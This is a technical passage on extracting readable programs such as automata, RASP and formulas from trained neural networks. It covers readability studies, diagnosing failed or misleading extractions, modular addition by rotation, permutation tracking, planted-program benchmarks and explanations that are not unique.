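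The best format may depend on the task. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier study in which users preferred trees to tables for games. It also cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people described a classifier's decisions faster and more accurately from unordered rules than from an ordered rule list. The second result is consistent with how hard it is to read a late rule in a decision list.

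Lage and colleagues then tested which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote sets of rules about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens should receive, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether changing the input would change the recommendation. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people for six experiments but analysed only 52 to 70 in each, mainly because many failed the practice questions.

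| Change to the rules | Effect on time for a correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more new concept | About 6 seconds longer |
| One more line | About 1 second longer |
| One more term in each rule's output | About 2 seconds longer |
| Defining concepts by name instead of writing them out each time | 8 seconds longer for food, 13 for medicine |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | No significant effect |

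The effects of lines and output terms were statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Lage and colleagues identify this setting as food in their text, but their results table points to medicine. None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the effects appeared in response time instead.

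Naming a long repeated fragment, as library learning does, reduces description length. But in this experiment, where each named concept occurred twice, people were faster when the rules repeated the concept in full. The rules had at most five such concepts, so the result may differ for longer programs. Still, an analyst shouldn't assume that moving code into a named helper function makes a short program easier to read.

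Total size may also be the wrong measure of a tree's readability. *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible*, a survey with 98 questions and 69 respondents, reports that measures based on branching and leaf depth are relevant to how well people understand a tree. So a large tree could be easy to use if most inputs reach an answer after a few tests.

### Checking a program for every input

The tasks so far mostly concern one input at a time. An analyst may also want to know whether a program can ever do something wrong, which is harder. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with formulas in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions over time such as "always stay away from the red players" and "reach the flag within 20 steps". It also reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal-logic formulas were interpretable, none of which had tested the claim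 on readers.

In one experiment, 62 adults each judged 30 formulas that restricted the moves of a team in a game of capture the flag. For each formula, they had to decide whether every permitted plan would win, some permitted plan could lose, or no plan was possible. They answered 45% correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%.

Participants saw each formula as symbols, as English text or as a decision tree. They tended to prefer the text. Neither the format nor the complexity of the formulas had a significant effect on accuracy, although the formulas ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

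Most errors were in the dangerous direction. Participants tended to call formulas valid, and they were usually wrong when a formula allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they find one winning plan. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) had some participants construct example plans before answering, with or without feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, and neither version differed significantly from a condition without the exercise.

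Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from a study in which people judged whether one given sequence of events satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher in that study, but its participants had training in logic and only two answers to choose from. This suggests having people follow an extracted program on particular inputs and using a solver to check claims about all inputs where the language permits it, as it does for automata.

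None of these experiments gave readers an automaton, a RASP program and a Python program from the same network. They show which features of a program to test, but they don't establish which target language is most readable.

### Reporting a comparison

Comparing a single program from each language works poorly, because one extraction may have favoured brevity and another accuracy. Comparing each language's frontier avoids this problem. An extracted program is on the frontier if no other program in the same language is smaller without being less faithful, or more faithful without being larger. All five bracket automata are on their frontier, including the one-state machine, so a reader can see how much faithfulness each extra state adds.

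Huang and colleagues plot such frontiers for their transformers. They measure size in lines, after pruning but before primitives replace the matrices, so the plots miss the savings from that replacement. The following procedure extends the idea to several languages:

1. Before extraction, choose a code for each language and fix the test inputs. Publish the code with the results, along with the list of primitives and libraries it takes for granted.
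2. Extract several programs in each language by varying its size limit or penalty: the number of states, the cost per rule, or the number of symbols in a formula.
3. Calculate each program's size in bits, including matrices, lookup tables and fitted constants. List unexplained functions and calls to trained models separately.
4. Select the frontier on one set of inputs and measure fidelity again on a held-out set. If an analyst tries hundreds of programs on the same inputs, some will match the network there by luck.
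5. Measure fidelity on longer inputs separately. An average over all lengths can hide a program that fails on the longest ones. If one output is rare, give the fidelity for each output as well.
6. Draw one frontier per language for each set of inputs, and give the size of the best program at several input lengths. Treat small differences in bits between languages as ties.
7. To support a claim about readability, give people programs with similar fidelity from the same network. Ask them to predict outputs, say what a changed input would do, and find an input on which the program fails. Record accuracy, time and confidence for each task.

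## Diagnosing failed and misleading extractions

When an extraction returns nothing usable, the analyst may conclude that the network has no simple algorithm when the target language or the search is at fault. The analyst may also accept a short, high-fidelity program even though the network computes the same answers in a different way.

### Why an extraction fails

Suppose an analyst searches for parity in the language of formulas over counts, without the remainder operator and with a limit of four symbols. The search tries all 568 expressions and finds none that works. This proves that the language has no parity program of four symbols or fewer, but not that parity is complicated. The search would succeed if the analyst added the remainder operator or allowed a fifth symbol.

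In a real extraction, the analyst doesn't know which change would help, so each possible explanation needs its own test.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The language lacks a primitive | Add the primitive and search again with the same size limit | A short program appears |
| The variables have the wrong data type | Allow another type, such as continuous values or angles | A short program appears |
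| The search is too weak | Build a network that contains a known program of similar size and search it | The search misses the known program |
| The network has no short program | Raise the size limit and try richer languages | The program keeps growing as the analyst demands higher fidelity or longer inputs |

Starting with the known program makes sense because the other tests use the same search. If the search misses a program that is certainly there, the analyst learns very little when it also fails after a new primitive is added.

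A new primitive can also make extraction succeed too easily, as "majority" would for any network that computes majority. The primitive should therefore do only part of the task, and the analyst should intervene on the network to check that it has an internal value matching the primitive's output.

Michaud and colleagues attribute MIPS's failure on majority to the network's continuous values. The failure is an example of using the wrong data type. Adding operators would not have helped, because the language could already express a suitable formula.

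A failed search alone can't establish the last explanation, since even an exhaustive search covers only programs up to a certain size in one language. The explanation is also about the network, not the task. A two-state machine can compute parity, but a network that has memorised the answers for eight-bit strings doesn't contain that machine.

### Transformers that resist decompilation

Huang and colleagues extracted D-RASP programs from most of their transformers that generalised to inputs longer than those in training, but from very few of the others. They regard these failures as a finding about transformers, since they think a network that does not generalise probably relies on heuristics and so has no short program to extract.

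The results give this view some support. For the same task, two models with different numbers of layers could both yield programs, while a third model, similar in size to one of them, yielded none. Successful extraction was therefore much more closely related to generalisation than to architecture. This fits earlier theory and experiments that link generalisation to short RASP programs.

In the main experiments, every failed extraction failed at the step that replaced layer normalisation with fixed scales. This shows that these networks depend on a rescaling that varies with the input, which the extracted programs cannot express. The language may be missing an operation for it.

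Huang and colleagues tested this by restoring the original layer normalisation and pruning the networks again. Most still needed many connections to match 90% of the original outputs. This is probably the best evidence for their view, because it removes the most obvious alternative. It isn't conclusive, because the pruning treated attention heads and MLPs as whole units. A connection between two units can combine many paths, and a short program might need only a few of them.

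Checkpoints from one training run suggest that extraction can fail even when a model has learned most of the algorithm. At step 1,400, a model for copying strings without repeated symbols was right on 99.9% of strings of up to 50 symbols, 99.2% of strings of 51 to 100, and 81.0% of longer ones, but no program extracted from it passed. The final model from the same run was at least 99% accurate at every length and yielded the induction-head program. The lookup was probably mostly in place by step 1,400. Extraction may have failed because the lookup still depended on the variable rescaling, or because errors on the longest strings prevented a match.

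The claim also has other exceptions, so it does not hold strictly. For example, two interleaved-majority models yielded programs but did not generalise. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program, though they think this is uncommon.

Planted programs could help test whether a failed extraction means that a network has no short program. An analyst could build a transformer that computes majority on strings of up to 50 bits and always outputs 0 on longer ones. This network contains a short program but does not generalise. If the pipeline recovers programs from many such networks, its failures on ordinary non-generalising networks become stronger evidence that they have no short program. If it misses the planted programs, those failures are weak evidence. Extracting a short, high-fidelity automaton or Python program from one of the networks where the pipeline failed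 would count against the broader claim that such networks hold no short program in any language. The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that this method seldom reduces small, non-generalising transformers to short D-RASP programs.

### Modular addition by rotation

A successful extraction can also give the wrong algorithm. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p, so 9 + 5 gives 2 when p = 12, as on a clock. In a language with a remainder operator, the program `(a + b) % p` is short and correct on every input.

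Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer trained on this task with p = 113 uses rotations instead:

1. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle 360°·k·a/p. The whole number k is called a frequency.
2. It combines the coordinates of the two points to get the cosine and sine of the sum of their angles. For example, cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.
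3. It scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the difference between this sum and the angle of c. The score is highest when the difference is zero, so the correct answer wins.

With p = 12 and k = 1, the numbers 9 and 5 have angles of 270° and 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the angle of 2.

With p = 113 and k = 1, the answers next to the correct one score only about 0.0015 less. A higher frequency spreads neighbouring numbers further apart, to about 127° at k = 40. Some other wrong answer then lies close to the correct one, but which one depends on the frequency. The network adds the scores from several frequencies, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

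*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a variation on this method, in which some networks average the two points instead of adding their angles. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of 210°, halfway between the centre of the circle and its edge. Doubling 210° also gives 420°, so the answer is still 2. The paper calls the angle-adding method the Clock and the averaging method the Pizza. It reports that small changes in a model's design or starting weights can determine which method it learns.

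An extraction method that scores programs by their outputs and length will select `(a + b) % p` for all these networks, because it is shorter than a program that spells out the rotations. For example, the formula `(b+a)%3` from MIPS summarises a lookup table, so it does not show how the network's MLP produces the table's values.

An ordinary interchange intervention may not reveal the difference. Suppose the analyst overwrites the remainder program's total, `a + b`, with the total from another input. The program then outputs the other input's answer. The network does too if the analyst overwrites its combined points at every frequency with those from the same input. The remainder program could therefore have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

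A more selective intervention can distinguish them. Suppose a rotation network for p = 12 uses frequencies 1 and 5. The analyst runs it on 9 + 5, whose answer is 2, but replaces only the frequency-5 point with the one from 1 + 3, whose answer is 4. The score of candidate c becomes

cos(30°·(2 − c)) + cos(150°·(4 − c))

This equals 1.5 for both 2 and 4 and is below 1 for every other candidate. The rotation method therefore predicts a tie between 2 and 4, which the remainder program can't produce because it stores a single total.

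The Clock and the Pizza choose the same final answer but differ in how strongly they score it. In the Pizza, the midpoint of 9 and 5 is half as far from the centre as the midpoint of 1 and 1, so at this frequency the answer 2 gets a weaker score for 9 + 5 than for 1 + 1. The Clock gives it the same score for both pairs. An analyst can look for this difference by comparing scores for many pairs with the same answer.

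### Two ways to track a permutation

Language models can also learn different algorithms for the same task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to track the order of three or five objects through a series of permutations, or reorderings. The model had to output the current order after each one. Three objects have six possible orders and five have 120, so an automaton with one state per order can do the task.

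Most of the experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, and trained it further on sequences of 100 permutations. The models learned one of two methods:

- The associative algorithm combines neighbouring permutations, then combines the results, much like the transformer shortcuts for automata. After l layers, each position holds the combined effect of the latest 2^l permutations.
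- The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the current order is an even or odd number of swaps away from the starting order. This is running parity again, with permutations that take an odd number of swaps in place of the 1s. It rules out half the orders, and the network then finds the right one among the rest by combining permutations as before.

To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues used two sequences that differed only in their first permutation. They ran the model on one sequence but, at one layer, replaced its activations from the first position up to position t with those from the other sequence. They checked whether the final answer changed to that of the other sequence. Each possible algorithm would produce a different pattern of results.

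| Possible algorithm | Positions to overwrite to change the final answer |
|---|---|
| One permutation at a time | One more position at each successive layer |
| All permutations together, in a fixed number of layers | After those layers, everything up to and including the last position |
| Associative | About twice as many positions at each successive layer |
| Parity-associative | About twice as many at each layer for everything except the parity; the parity soon requires the last position too |

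Some models followed the associative pattern and others the parity-associative one. In the second group, overwriting the middle layers produced answers with the wrong parity, as expected from that algorithm. Few other algorithms would lead to this error, so it is more informative than a general drop in accuracy.

Li and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a value from a network's activations. Probes could recover the parity from early layers in the parity-associative models, but only from the last layer or not at all in the associative models. The probes and interventions always sorted the models into the same two groups. Neither method found signs that any model processed the permutations one at a time, as an automaton does.

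Even the order of the training examples could determine which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative algorithm and the parity-associative algorithm. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained and the parity-associative one if they had not. Training pretrained Pythia models on parity first made them consistently learn the parity-associative algorithm.

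The choice also affected how the models failed. Associative models generally did better on long sequences. As sequences got longer, parity-associative models began to get the order wrong while still getting its parity right. Ordinary tests at the training length would not reveal this difference.

Extraction could produce the same six-state automaton from models that use either algorithm, with 100% fidelity at the training length. To distinguish the algorithms, the target language must express which positions a network combines and in what order, as RASP dialects can. Even then, Li and colleagues warn that the patterns they tested are necessary but not sufficient to establish that a network uses a given algorithm, since its real mechanism may be more complicated.

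### Planted programs

Researchers don't know the right program for an ordinary trained network in advance. *Tracr* avoids this problem by compiling a RASP program into transformer weights. An analyst can run an extraction method on the compiled network and compare the result with the original program. If the target language can express that program but the method misses it, the method is at fault.

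Success on compiled networks is harder to interpret because these networks are unusually tidy. *Tracr* gives each variable its own part of the residual stream and includes only the components that the program needs. Its networks also have no layer normalisation, the step at which many of Huang and colleagues' extractions failed. So a method that recovers every compiled program could still fail on most trained transformers.

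Tests on compiled networks also favour languages similar to the one the network was compiled from. A network compiled from a short RASP program necessarily has a short RASP description, but an equivalent automaton may be enormous or not exist. If an analyst instead set a recurrent network's weights to copy the six-state bracket machine, the test would favour automaton extraction. Neither test would show which language suits networks trained on examples.

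*InterpBench* (2024) makes the weights more realistic. It provides 85 transformers trained to reproduce the internal steps of *Tracr* networks as well as their outputs. Training replaces the activations of corresponding parts in both networks with those from another input, and adjusts the new network until both respond in the same way. The collection also has one transformer based on a hand-coded circuit for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". All the other planted algorithms still come from RASP.

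For a fairer comparison, an analyst could plant programs from every candidate language, such as ten automata, ten decision lists and ten RASP programs of similar size, and try to extract each one in every language. If RASP extraction did best only on the networks with planted RASP programs, its advantage would come from the choice of test.

Planted programs can also test methods that compare networks without producing a program. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that all check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two detect duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva produced 100 networks for each program, with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate.

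One method repeatedly takes two networks with program A and one with program B, and checks whether the internal representations of the two A networks are more similar to each other than to those of the B network. It then does the same with two B networks and one A network. If A and B are the same program, each check should succeed about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the networks with the same program are always more alike, the score is 0.

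The scores were high for networks with the same program and averaged 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. Among the four sorting programs, the average was 0.43, so the score also reflects partial similarity. Sun and Toneva then applied the method to language models completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

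An analyst can use such a score to check an extraction. If two networks have a very low score but the extraction method returns the same program for both, that program may be wrong for at least one of them, or too general to capture the difference. The score depends on interventions that correctly produce variants with the same algorithm, so a low score is a reason to investigate further rather than proof of an error.

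### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Interventions can rule out many wrong programs, but several may remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could examine every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

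There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, for example:

- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

The researchers tried two approaches. In one, they started with a candidate algorithm and looked for units that matched its intermediate values under interventions. They tested two algorithms, and each matched perfectly in more than one place. In the other, they first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, then tried to interpret the units in each part. Many parts computed it perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations.

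A unit's activations can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a unit's value is 0 for input 00, 1 for 01 and 10, and 2 for 11. If the analyst counts every value above 0.5 as true, the unit computes "or". With a threshold of 1.5, it computes "and". The other units must be consistent with the chosen interpretation, but more than one complete explanation often meets that requirement.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but give different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The first kind of incompatibility matters more for program extraction, since a D-RASP program doesn't record where in the network an operation takes place.

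These tiny networks may also exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four inputs, so there are just 16 ways to pair an original input with the source of a swapped value. A wrong algorithm has many more chances to make a false prediction on a task with thousands of inputs. But a larger network also has more places where an analyst might find a match, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to accept multiple explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. Someone who needs a single explanation could instead adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. `(a + b) % p` may be good enough for an analyst who only wants to predict outputs, but one who wants to edit the network's weights needs to know that the network uses rotations.

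Work on language models suggests that some explanations that look different describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models copy a token that followed the same sequence earlier in the text. They ran a standard circuit-finding method on groups of tokens that differed in frequency and repeated each extraction, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found for one group also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance, and swapping internal values between groups left the computation intact.

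Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules, to check that their tests could detect a real difference. One cue required the model to copy a token from the input, and another required it to use a memorised pairing. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the tests found different circuits with different functions. This makes the negative result for common and rare tokens more convincing, although the tests could have missed differences in individual features or token positions.

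A common evaluation can also make an extraction look better than it is. It keeps all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including those the method did not select. In their work, this raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. An analyst should therefore test the extracted program without the parts of the network it leaves out.

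However, some ambiguity remains in larger models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests on pretrained language models from three families as they answered questions. The tests covered every subset of the neuron groups that an analysis would ordinarily report. More than one group could be enough on its own to produce an answer. Such alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

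Repeating an extraction can show how much of the result is arbitrary. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. For programs, an analyst can vary the random seed, the test inputs and the list of primitives, then look for an intervention for which the resulting programs give different predictions. Running any such intervention on the network can rule out some of the programs.
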